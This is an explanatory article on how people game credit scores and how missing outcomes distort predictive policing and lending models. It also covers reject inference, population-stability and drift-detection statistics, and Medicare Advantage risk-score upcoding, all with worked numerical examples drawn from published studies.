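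Keeping the scoring formula secret is less effective against someone who can apply many times and compare the results, as the man with the 30 SIM cards did. Secrecy stops casual attempts to game the score, but people who can profit from months of work can still figure out the formula. It also prevents honest applicants from learning which changes would help them.

Retraining may never produce a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a regression rule with three behaviours, one of them easy to game. Its squared error was 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people changed their behaviour in response. Retraining moved the weight to the other behaviours and reduced the error to 1,491, but the next round moved it back. The rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds, though every version looked accurate on the data available when it was fitted. The robust rule had an error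 of about 7 both before and after people responded.

The researchers chose the numbers in that simulation to show how serious the problem can be. With the costs measured in Kenya, retraining did much better. The LASSO rules came close to the robust rules' accuracy after about four rounds, but then got worse, slightly for income and more for intelligence. A lender that stopped at the fourth round would do quite well, but it wouldn't know it had reached the best round. Each round also requires the lender to make loans with a flawed score and wait to see who defaults.

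The law may also limit secrecy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions that affect them. A lender could arguably satisfy this by naming the main reasons for a refusal without publishing every weight. The experiment only compared giving people no information about the formula with giving them the whole formula and a calculator, so it doesn't show how much gaming a partial explanation would cause. Applicants told "you send too many texts" would know which way to change their behavior but not by how much. That uncertainty might discourage some risk-averse applicants from trying.

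### When some people can game more cheaply

Even when everyone can see the scoring formula, some people are better able to use it than others. In the invented example, the regression rule gives people who are good at gaming 12 extra points for effort equivalent to 6 points, and gives the others 4 extra points for effort equivalent to 2. The lender then subtracts 8 points from everyone. After accounting for effort, the skilled group is 2 points worse off than if nobody had gamed the score, and the unskilled group is 6 points worse off. A person who refuses to game loses 8. Each person therefore does better by gaming the score, although everyone would prefer that nobody did.

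The robust rule shrinks these losses to about 0.2 points for the skilled group, 0.5 for the unskilled and 0.7 for a person who refuses to game. In this case the more accurate rule is also fairer and leads people to waste less effort, because it rewards gaming less.

Accuracy and fairness can conflict when the decision is yes or no. Suppose a lender requires a score of 10, learns that applicants typically add 4 points by gaming, and raises the requirement to 14. A reliable borrower with a natural score of 12 now has to game to get a loan she deserves. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt define social burden as the money or effort that such qualified people must spend to be accepted. They prove that, in their model, a stricter threshold that helps the institution always increases this burden, and that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged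 groups.

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019), Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan study two groups, one of which can game a decision rule more easily than the other. The best rule for the designer wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the disadvantaged one. They also find cases in which a subsidy to help the disadvantaged group game the rule leaves both groups worse off and benefits only the designer.

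Even a strategy-robust rule can favour people who are good at gaming. If they also tend to repay their loans, perhaps because they are better educated, gaming helps to identify good borrowers. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that their method then gives more weight to the behaviour people are gaming. This improves the predictions, but a reliable borrower who is bad with phones would be penalised for belonging to a group that repays less often. A lender concerned about this would have to compare errors across groups, since the method minimises only the average error.

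### Rules that reward real improvement

Participants could not change the traits that the Kenyan rules were meant to predict by changing the behaviours that the rules measured. Making more calls does not raise a person's income, so every response to the income rule was gaming or wasted effort. Some researchers therefore propose using only features that affect the outcome. The 2023 draft compares this to an exam for which students prepare by learning the subject. It also notes that a rule limited to such features may predict less well. Calls and texts may help predict income without affecting it, and a lender that ignored them would have less information about new applicants.

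Saving in a mobile money account could be a better basis for a loan, because a borrower with savings can still repay after a bad week. As with card balances, the lender would have to look at several months, since a borrower could raise the balance for a day by borrowing from a cousin. To raise a six-month average, the borrower would usually have to save. A rule can therefore resist gaming and reward improvement if the easiest way to get a better score is to become more likely to repay.

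Lending history can work similarly. A lender might start every customer with a $5 loan and offer more after each repayment, so that the score rewards the behaviour the lender wants. A borrower could still abuse this by repaying several small loans in order to default on a large one. To make that unprofitable, the lender could raise the limit slowly enough that the fees from the small loans cover the eventual loss. Honest customers would then have to wait longer for a loan large enough to be useful.

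## Policing forecasts, refused loans and missing outcomes

A Kenyan lender that starts a new customer with a $5 loan finds out whether she repays it, but a lender that refuses her never learns whether she would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, also arises outside lending. Judges learn whether defendants reoffend before trial only if they release them, and hospitals confirm a diagnosis only in patients they test. Police patrols record crimes in the streets they visit but learn of crimes elsewhere only if somebody reports them.

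### Two districts and one officer

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur and suggests where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces this to a model with two districts and one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen with probability equal to its share of all past crime records. If the officer finds a crime, that district gains a record. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn, after the game of drawing a coloured ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. The model assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which favours the software. The goal is for a district with 60% of the crime to get 60% of the patrols.

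Suppose crime is equally common in both districts and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits, but past practice has left 60 records in district A and 40 in district B. Of the next 100 visits, about 60 go to A, where the officer finds 6 crimes, and 40 go to B, where the officer finds 4. The records are now 66 and 44, so A still has 60% of them, and the next 100 visits will be split the same way.

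In practice, discoveries vary by chance. Ensign and colleagues show that when crime rates are equal, district A's share of visits eventually settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, A's share usually ends up between 50% and 70%. If they start with one record each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

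Unequal crime rates lead to a different result. In the next example, patrols find a crime on 20% of visits to East and 10% of visits to West. Both districts start with ten records, and the police make 100 visits per round. The figures are averages.

| Round | Visits to East | Visits to West | Found in East | Found in West | East's share of records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 57.1% |
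| 2 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 62.0% |
| 3 | 62.0 | 38.0 | 12.4 | 3.8 | 65.5% |
| 4 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 13.1 | 3.5 | 68.2% |
| 5 | 68.2 | 31.8 | 13.6 | 3.2 | 70.4% |

East has two-thirds of the crime, so it should get two-thirds of the patrols. Its share of patrols passes two-thirds after four rounds and reaches 90% after about sixty. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if their crime rates are as close as 11% and 10%.

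With rates that close, the process can take a very long time to approach its limit. If both districts start with ten records and chance plays no part, one district will have twice as many records as the other only after nearly 300,000 visits, or almost 800 years at one visit a day. For similar districts, the starting records therefore matter far more than the eventual limit. The process runs faster if the gap in crime rates is larger. It also runs faster if the software discards old records, because recent discoveries then make up more of the total.

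### Discounting discoveries in heavily patrolled places

If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts, the police should expect nine times as many discoveries there even when crime is equally common in both. Ensign and colleagues therefore propose discarding each discovery with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. With a 10% discovery rate, police making 100 visits would find 9 crimes in the heavily patrolled district and 1 in the other. They would keep a tenth of the 9 and nine-tenths of the 1, so each district would gain 0.9 records on average. Ensign and colleagues prove that their urn model then settles at the true ratio of crime rates.

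This filter discards 82% of the discoveries in the example. Survey statisticians use a less wasteful version, which keeps every record but gives less weight to those from places that were more likely to be visited. Both versions change only the software's input data, so a police force could use them without the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter in 300 one-year runs of a simulation of PredPol, a widely used forecasting program. The filtered forecasts were noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio, whereas the unfiltered ones varied wildly between runs and did not settle there.

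The filter corrects for how often officers visit a district, but not for what they do there. If officers search more people per visit in one district, they will find more crime there even if the true crime rate is the same as elsewhere, and the filter will not remove that difference from the data. It also provides no information about a district that officers never visit.

### Drug crime in Oakland

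To show that police records misrepresent crime, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many people used drugs in each part of Oakland, California, by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, apart from differences in population density. But West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, which have largely non-white, low-income populations, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

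The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records. Like a model of earthquake aftershocks, the algorithm temporarily raises the predicted crime rate at a location after each crime recorded there. For every day of 2011, the researchers identified the places it would have selected for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

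That result involved no feedback loop, because the algorithm only reproduced a pattern already in the records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac reran the simulation for the same year and added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent a patrol. The predicted crime rate in those places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% is an assumption, not a measurement of what Oakland's officers would have found. The loop is also weaker than in the urn model, because the added crimes can never exceed a fifth of those police actually recorded there.

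Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The area with the most records had 87 times as many incidents as a randomly chosen area (609 against 7), but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high. When the model was updated only with incidents that patrols discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area, although that area's correct share of patrols was 61%.

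Critics pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home, so an estimate based on where users live may misplace the crimes. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. This makes the estimate reasonable for possession but weaker for dealing, which may really be concentrated on certain streets. She adds, correctly, that the simulated loop doesn't depend on the estimate, because extra discoveries would distort even perfect records. However, the finding that patrols would have been out of proportion to drug use does depend on the estimate.

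### Whether reported crime solves the problem

PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it avoids forecasting drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Most such systems focus on crimes like burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol was nearby.

In the urn model, this appears to be a substantial defence. Ensign and colleagues conclude that adding residents' reports to patrols' discoveries weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. With the two sources weighted equally and Oakland's estimated rates, their formula gives the busiest area about 66% of the patrols instead of the correct 61%. That error is 5 percentage points, compared with 39 when the records contain only patrols' discoveries.

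That calculation assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes, but Lum points out that reporting varies between neighbourhoods too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in which Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, removed crimes from the data according to how often victims in each district report them, and then ran two forecasting models. Both models predicted too few hotspots where reporting was low, whatever the real crime rate. Victims' reports are therefore selective labels as well, but here the likely harm is too little protection in places where people don't call the police.

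The strength of the loop also depends on what officers do when they arrive. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a controlled field experiment in which officers made very few arrests while patrolling predicted hotspots, and arrests for commonly over-policed crimes did not rise. Patrols like these add few records to the data that feeds the loop, so they do little to strengthen it. The researchers, who have helped police forces build systems for predicting hotspots, recommend training officers to avoid aggressive tactics.

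### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the best-known evidence from a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three Los Angeles police divisions gave patrol officers a daily map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to visit when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst picked them on the other days. The officers did not know which method had been used. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

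The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were also about the same, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
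|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The figures for North Hollywood are adjusted for its smaller number of algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise, so the algorithm seems mainly to have changed where officers made arrests.

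This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests much more skewed than the analysts' maps did. But, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show that the arrests were unbiased, because the analysts and the algorithm could share the same bias. The arrest counts inside the boxes are also small. In Foothill, officers arrested only two Black people in the analyst's boxes during the whole trial, so a moderate shift could have gone unnoticed. Arrest data also leave out stops and searches, which are far more common. Brantingham and colleagues disclose in the published article that two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol and were its directors.

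The trial could not have detected a feedback loop. Each division switched between the algorithm and the analyst from day to day, so crimes recorded on the algorithm's days became part of the history available on the analyst's days, and any loop would have affected both methods. A test for one would have to assign whole districts to a single method for years and compare their crime records with surveys of crime victims.

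The Oakland and Los Angeles studies therefore address different questions. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, notes that the Oakland study did not use predictions the company had made for a police force. The Markup did examine such predictions, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports its finding that they were often orders of magnitude more numerous in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. This shows where the software directed attention, but determining how much of the difference was mistaken would again require a measure of crime that did not come from the police.

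### A simulation of Baltimore and the position in 2026

Semsar and colleagues compared forecasting software with the usual alternative, hotspot policing, which sends officers to places where crime was concentrated in the past. In their 300-day simulation of Baltimore, feedback biased patrols under both methods. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer one. In some cases the bias sent too many patrols to white neighbourhoods. A police force that replaces the software with hotspot policing may therefore still have a feedback loop, and the Oakland result does not show which neighbourhoods would be over-policed in another city.

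Chapman and colleagues simulated a city in which crime occurred at random. PredPol's algorithm still produced clear hotspots after 48 days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. The same effect occurs in the urn with equal districts. Limited staff may be part of the cause, since only the ten highest-ranked places received patrols and crime elsewhere could not be discovered.

Police still use crime forecasting, though their recent interest in AI has centred on searching video, phone records and case files. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries* lists a West Midlands Police model that predicts knife crime in England as a deployed example. In February 2026, University of South Florida researchers began a pilot with police in Sarasota to forecast crime and help place patrols, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report. The Spokesman-Review's *Police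 use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported in July that the United States had no consistent national framework for police AI. The National Policing Institute likewise wrote in *American Policing Is Adopting AI Faster Than It Can Govern It* (2026) that it knew of no American agency with a proven accountability framework that others could copy. That report drew on a roundtable of just over a dozen agencies and covered AI in general, so it cannot show how many forces use forecasts or check them for feedback loops.

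### The applicants a lender never hears from

A lender's missing data cause a different kind of error. Suppose a lender accepts applicants whose predicted risk of default is at most 8%. It once made 50 loans to people who had recently moved to the country, and by bad luck six of them defaulted, so its model estimates the group's risk at 12%, although the true rate is 5%. The lender now refuses all such applicants, so it gets no new data on whether they repay, and the estimate stays at 12% however often it retrains the model.

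Now suppose the same model makes the opposite mistake about self-employed people, estimating their risk at 5% when it is 12%. The lender makes 1,000 loans to them, about 120 default, and the lender refuses them after retraining the model on these results. Retraining therefore corrects estimates that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic. The remaining errors don't show up in the lender's accuracy figures, because those figures cover only the loans it made.

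Another lender may accept some of the refused applicants, and a credit bureau can then show whether they repaid. But that loan may differ in size or interest rate, and the rate itself can affect whether someone defaults. If all lenders use similar models, they may all refuse the same applicants, leaving no other loan to check.

### What reject inference assumes

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference, a group of methods for estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid. In a simple version, the lender fits a model to accepted applicants, uses it to predict outcomes for refused ones, adds these predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes, and refits the model. The key assumption is that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded features.

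Reject inference based on the score fails for the careful lender in the earlier example, which telephoned employers and refused 100 of its 1,000 applicants. Of the 900 it accepted, 4% defaulted. The method would assign the same 4% risk to the refused applicants, although 30% of them would have defaulted.

A lender could not detect this mistake from its records of accepted loans, which would show 36 defaults out of 900 whether none or all of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted. The default rate among all 1,000 applicants could therefore be anything from 3.6% to 13.6%, and only an assumption about the refused applicants can narrow the range. Some lenders assume that refused applicants are riskier by a certain factor, which may be more realistic but also cannot be checked from accepted loans.

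A lender that strictly follows its model avoids the problem of unrecorded telephone calls, but if it refuses everyone with a score below 620, it has no accepted applicants at 600 to compare with the refused ones. It must assume that the relation between score and default is the same below the cutoff as above it. Adding predictions for refused applicants to the data provides no new evidence for this assumption. If the lender enters each refused applicant's predicted risk as the outcome and refits a logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores, it gets exactly the same model, which now appears to be based on more people.

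### Retraining on accepted applicants

Performative prediction theory usually assumes that the operator sees everyone's outcome after deploying a model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop that assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their version, people respond to a lender's model, and the lender accepts applicants who score above a threshold. It sees every applicant's features but learns only whether the accepted applicants repay.

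Retraining a lending model just once on accepted applicants alone can provably produce a model as far as possible from the one that full data would give. In one example, 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. With full data, the best value is zero, and the lender accepts everyone. If the lender starts at any value above zero, it refuses the large group, sees everyone in the small group repay, and moves the number to its upper limit. It then continues to refuse 90% of applicants, even though they would all repay.

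Nobody in this example changes their behaviour, so missing outcomes alone can make retraining go wrong. The model is deliberately crude, since a normal credit model can raise one group's score without lowering another's. The proof therefore shows only that retraining has no general guarantee in this setting, not how badly a typical lender's model would perform.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose giving each refused applicant a range of possible repayment rates and fitting the model to a cautious upper estimate of the loss over that range. For accepted applicants, the lender uses the real outcomes. If full data would lead retraining to a stable model, this method eventually stays within a distance of

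κ/(1 − η)

of it. Here κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can introduce in one round, and η is εβ/γ, the factor by which each round of ordinary retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model. If η is 0.5, the total error can be twice the error from one round. If people react so strongly that η is 0.9, it can be ten times as large. Narrower ranges for refused applicants make κ smaller.

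The lender can narrow the range of possible repayment rates for refused applicants by comparing them with similar people it accepted at any time in the past. To do this, it must assume a limit on how quickly repayment rates change as applicants' features change. If accepted applicants repay 80% of the time and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants' features, refused applicants two units away would repay at least 50% of the time.

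The researchers tested the method over 400 rounds in a simulated loan market based on historical credit scores. It came closer to the stable model than any alternative that lacked the missing outcomes. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues had found that reusing data from earlier rounds helped ordinary retraining, but it made almost no difference here because the old data also came only from accepted applicants. In the main tests, the researchers assumed that the lender knew the limit on how quickly repayment rates could change. Setting this limit up to 50% too high or too low did little harm in the simulation, but the guarantee may no longer hold if the lender sets it too low.

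This limit has the same weakness as the assumption behind reject inference. Valdrighi and colleagues state that under a strict threshold the limit is "not identifiable from accepted samples alone". In one additional test, they estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. Their method is still an improvement because it uses a range instead of a single guess for each refused applicant and shows how much the result depends on the limit.

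### Missing visits and missing loans

The police force with two equal districts had the information it needed to correct its mistake. In the first round, officers found 6 crimes in 60 visits to one district and 4 in 40 visits to the other, which is one crime per ten visits in both. The force mistakenly compared the number of crimes found instead of the number found per visit. A force that keeps good patrol logs can therefore look for this loop in its own data.

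Without that comparison, more data only make the error more convincing. An analyst who treated the first 100 records as a random sample of crime would estimate district A's share at 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. After 100 more rounds, with 1,100 records, the margin would be about 3 points, and the true share of 50%, which was just possible at first, would appear to be ruled out.

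The lender's estimate for newcomers never becomes more certain, because it always rests on the same 50 loans. Six defaults out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 24%, so the group might be creditworthy. The lender already divides defaults by loans, and it cannot find the true rate by recalculating old records. It would have to lend to some of the people its model rejects. A police force has the same problem in districts that its software never selects, for crimes that only patrols discover, such as drug possession.

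## Measuring drift in a credit score

A lender knows this month's credit scores at once but may need a year to learn how many of this month's borrowers will default. Risk teams therefore watch the scores for early signs of trouble. Each month, they compare the people they are scoring with the people whose records they used to build the model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) examines this practice.

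Drift may affect a score's inputs or how those inputs relate to outcomes, and one event can cause both. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a score treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender then checks everybody's file before sending offers. Every person gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Monthly statistics can show that the number of enquiries has risen, but not that an enquiry is now a weaker sign of risk.

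### The population stability index

The most widely used of these statistics is the population stability index. The team divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of current applicants with its share when the model was built:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all the bands. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no band can cancel out another.

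| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | Logarithm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.105 | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.061 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25, like this lender's, calls for an investigation, and a higher one may require rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the index's name and these levels to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use the levels without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

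The index does not show the direction of a change. If the expected and actual columns were swapped, the applicants would have become worse instead of better, and the index would still be 0.135.

The reliability of the index also depends on the number of applicants. If the population has not changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than the number of bands. With three bands and 1,000 applicants, chance alone would push the index above 0.006 in only one month out of twenty, so 0.135 would reflect a real change. With 40 applicants, the same threshold is about 0.15, so 0.135 could easily be noise.

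More bands make false alarms more likely. Potgieter and colleagues simulated ten equal bands with no change in the population. With 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples, high enough to suggest rebuilding a model that was still sound. With 100 borrowers, this happened in fewer than 1%. Portfolios this small exist, particularly in lending to companies.

Large portfolios have the opposite problem. If the shares in a lender's three bands move from 20, 50 and 30% to 12, 48 and 40%, and it has a million borrowers, the high band has gained 100,000 people. Yet the index is only 0.07, and the usual rule requires no action. In another simulation, the researchers shifted the population so that the true index was 0.10. With 500 borrowers, the measured index almost never reached 0.25. They count this as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but a good estimate should stay well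 below 0.25, and Lewis's rule calls for an investigation at 0.10 anyway.

Under their alternative, the lender decides how far any band's share may move before it matters, then calculates alarm levels from that tolerance, the sample size and the number of bands. This is a clear improvement in principle, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal bands, closer monitoring begins when each band of 500 shifts by about 15 people. A large bank that followed the recommendation might still investigate changes too small to affect its losses.

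### Features and distances

A team can calculate the same index for each feature, where it is called the characteristic stability index. This can reveal changes that offset each other in the score. For example, if applicants' incomes and card balances both fall, the average score may barely move even though the applicant population has changed. A high index for one feature justifies only a closer look, since that feature may carry little weight in the score.

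The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two sets of cumulative shares. In the example, the low and middle bands together should contain 70% of applicants but contain 55%. No other band boundary has a larger gap, so the distance is 15 percentage points. Credit analysts also use the name for the distance between the scores of people who default and those of people who repay. That distance measures how well a score separates the two groups, not whether the population has changed.

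The distance is too sensitive to use as a statistical test at a large bank. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider 100,000 customers, of whom 50.5% are men, compared with 50% when the model was built. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although the stability index is only 0.0001, a thousandth of the lowest customary alarm level. They also propose a measure that is easier to explain to managers, the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each band. In the example, the overlap is 10 + 45 + 30 = 85%, so 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old pattern.

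### Defaults by month of lending

To learn whether a score still corresponds to the same risk of default, a lender has to compare predicted with observed defaults. It should group loans by the month it made them. New loans have had little time to default, so a lender that doubles its lending may report a falling overall default rate even if each month's loans are worse than the last.

Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month and predicts that 2% will default within six months.

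| Month of lending | Predicted defaults within six months | Observed defaults within six months |
|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 41 |
| February | 40 | 38 |
| March | 40 | 52 |
| April | 40 | 63 |

The number of defaults typically varies by about six by chance, so the March figure is suspicious, and the April figure exceeds the prediction by almost four times that amount. The team has to wait until October for the April result, and it learns nothing about the applicants it refused.

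Grouping loans by the month they were made also helps separate gaming from a recession. If a recession begins in June, borrowers from both January and April default more from June onwards. If a trick for raising scores spreads in March, it affects only loans made from March onwards. The pattern would look the same if the lender relaxed its own checks in March, so the team still has to find out what changed that month.

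### A detector that updates with every outcome

A lender can test for drift each time it learns the outcome of a loan, instead of waiting for a monthly table. The Drift Detection Method, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks a model's error rate. Granting a loan amounts to predicting that the borrower will repay, so a lender can count each default as an error.

Let p be the share of errors after i outcomes, and let s = √(p(1 − p)/i) be its standard error. The method stores p₀ and s₀, the values of p and s when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p₀ + 2s₀ and declares drift when p + s reaches p₀ + 3s₀. It saves the cases that arrive after the warning, and if it then declares drift, it fits a new model to them and starts counting again.

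For example, if 100 of a lender's first 2,000 loans default, p is 0.05 and s is about 0.0049. If this is the lowest point so far, the warning level is 0.0597 and the drift level is 0.0646. If later borrowers default at a rate of 10%, the overall rate rises slowly because the 2,000 older outcomes still count. Leaving chance aside, the warning comes after about 220 more outcomes and the drift alarm after about 490. With 20,000 older outcomes at the same 5% default rate, the alarm would come after about 1,300.

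ADWIN (adaptive windowing) reduces this delay by testing only a window of recent outcomes. It repeatedly splits the window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part if their averages differ by more than chance would explain.

If the drift comes from gaming, automatic retraining may only start another round of it, as in the Kenyan simulation. A lender may do better to investigate when the alarm goes off.

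### When the index is zero and defaults rise

The next table shows a case that the stability index cannot detect. The share of applicants in each band is exactly as expected, but every applicant is 50% more likely to default.

| Score band | Expected and actual share | Predicted default | Observed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Middle | 50% | 5% | 7.5% |
| High | 30% | 2% | 3% |
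| All applicants | 100% | 5.5% | 8.25% |

The stability index and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance are both zero. A test of whether the model ranks borrowers correctly would also show little wrong, since borrowers in the low band still default six times as often as those in the high band. Only a comparison of predicted with observed defaults reveals the error.

Gaming can produce this pattern by hiding a recession's effect on scores. Suppose a recession lowers every applicant's score by 20 points, while a trick that spreads online raises every score by 20. The distribution of scores stays the same, but each applicant is as risky as someone who used to score 20 points less. If risk rises by half with each 20-point fall, the result is the table above. The index for each feature would reveal this, because card balances and the gamed feature would have moved in different directions.

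In other cases, the risk at a given score changes even though the borrowers' features don't. Mortgage lenders who stopped telephoning employers changed what a score of 620 meant without changing anything in the borrowers' files. The loan itself can also alter the risk. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a lending example in which the distribution of scores is fixed, but receiving a loan makes a borrower more or less likely to default, depending on whether the extra cash or the extra debt matters more. When the bank lowers its cutoff, the newly accepted borrowers' risk changes while their scores stay the same.

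### Signs of gaming

People who game a score have little reason to go far beyond the cutoff, so they tend to bunch just above it. Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 620 and receives 400 applications with scores from 600 to 609, 250 from 610 to 619, 570 from 620 to 629 and 410 from 630 to 639. If the counts changed smoothly with score, the two middle groups would each have about 405, so roughly 160 people seem to have moved from just below the cutoff to just above it.

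It is better to count applications than loans, because lenders' own checks can cause a jump in loans at a cutoff score, as they did at 620 in subprime mortgages, and that jump could easily be mistaken for gaming by borrowers. Honest people who wait to apply until their score reaches the cutoff also bunch there, so it helps to check whether the higher scores last for some months after the decision.

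Another sign of gaming is drift only in features that are easy to change. A recession tends to affect many features at once, including savings, balances and late payments, while gaming should mostly affect the easy ones. For a phone-based score like the Kenyan one, gaming is plausible if the index is high for texts and close to zero for incoming calls, which are harder to change. A cut in the price of texts could have the same effect, but it would also change the behaviour of people who are not applying for loans.

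Finally, scores may rise without any improvement in outcomes. In the first table, the shares of applicants in the three bands moved from 20, 50 and 30% to 10, 45 and 45%. With predicted default rates of 12, 5 and 2%, overall defaults should fall from 5.5% to 4.35%. If 435 of 10,000 loans to the new applicants defaulted, they really were better risks and the index of 0.135 was harmless, but if 550 defaulted, the higher scores did not reflect lower risk. A recession could also explain the missing improvement, so the lender needs a comparison group.

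Many banks already have a comparison group, because they rescore existing customers every month to estimate future losses. Customers who don't plan to apply for anything have no reason to game the score. If the share in the high band rose by three percentage points among these customers and by 15 among applicants, the economy probably explains about three points of the applicants' increase. The other 12 could come from gaming or from a change in who applied.

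### Medicare as a comparison population

American health insurance provides a large-scale example of this method and the arguments it can cause. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for each service they provide. People can instead join a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government then pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score that depends partly on the member's recorded diagnoses.

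A higher score brings the insurer more money. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. His insurer would have received $8,010 for him in 2022, or $11,630 if it had also recorded vascular disease. Insurers look for additional diagnoses by reviewing old medical charts and arranging health assessments. Most doctors in traditional Medicare earn the same whatever diagnoses they record, so their patients can serve as a comparison group.

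Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimate that people in private plans have risk scores 6 to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. Comparing the two groups directly could mislead if sicker people preferred one type of insurance. Geruso and Layton (2015), the working-paper version, therefore examined how older people's overall average score changed as private plans gained market share. Switching plans does not in itself make the population sicker, so if the average score rises with the private plans' share and health does not decline to match, the recording of illnesses has probably changed.

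MedPAC's latest estimate is that scores for people in private plans in 2026 are about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, reduces all the plans' scores by 5.9%, which is the legal minimum, and has never applied a larger cut. That leaves a gap of about 3.5% (1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.035), which MedPAC rounds to 4% and values at $22 billion.

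News reports often cite a larger figure from the same work, $76 billion in extra payments. Most of this, $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, in which private plans attract people who would cost less than their risk scores predict even if insurers recorded no extra diagnoses. Selection can also make a bank's applicants differ from its existing customers, so the bank shouldn't attribute every difference between them to gaming.

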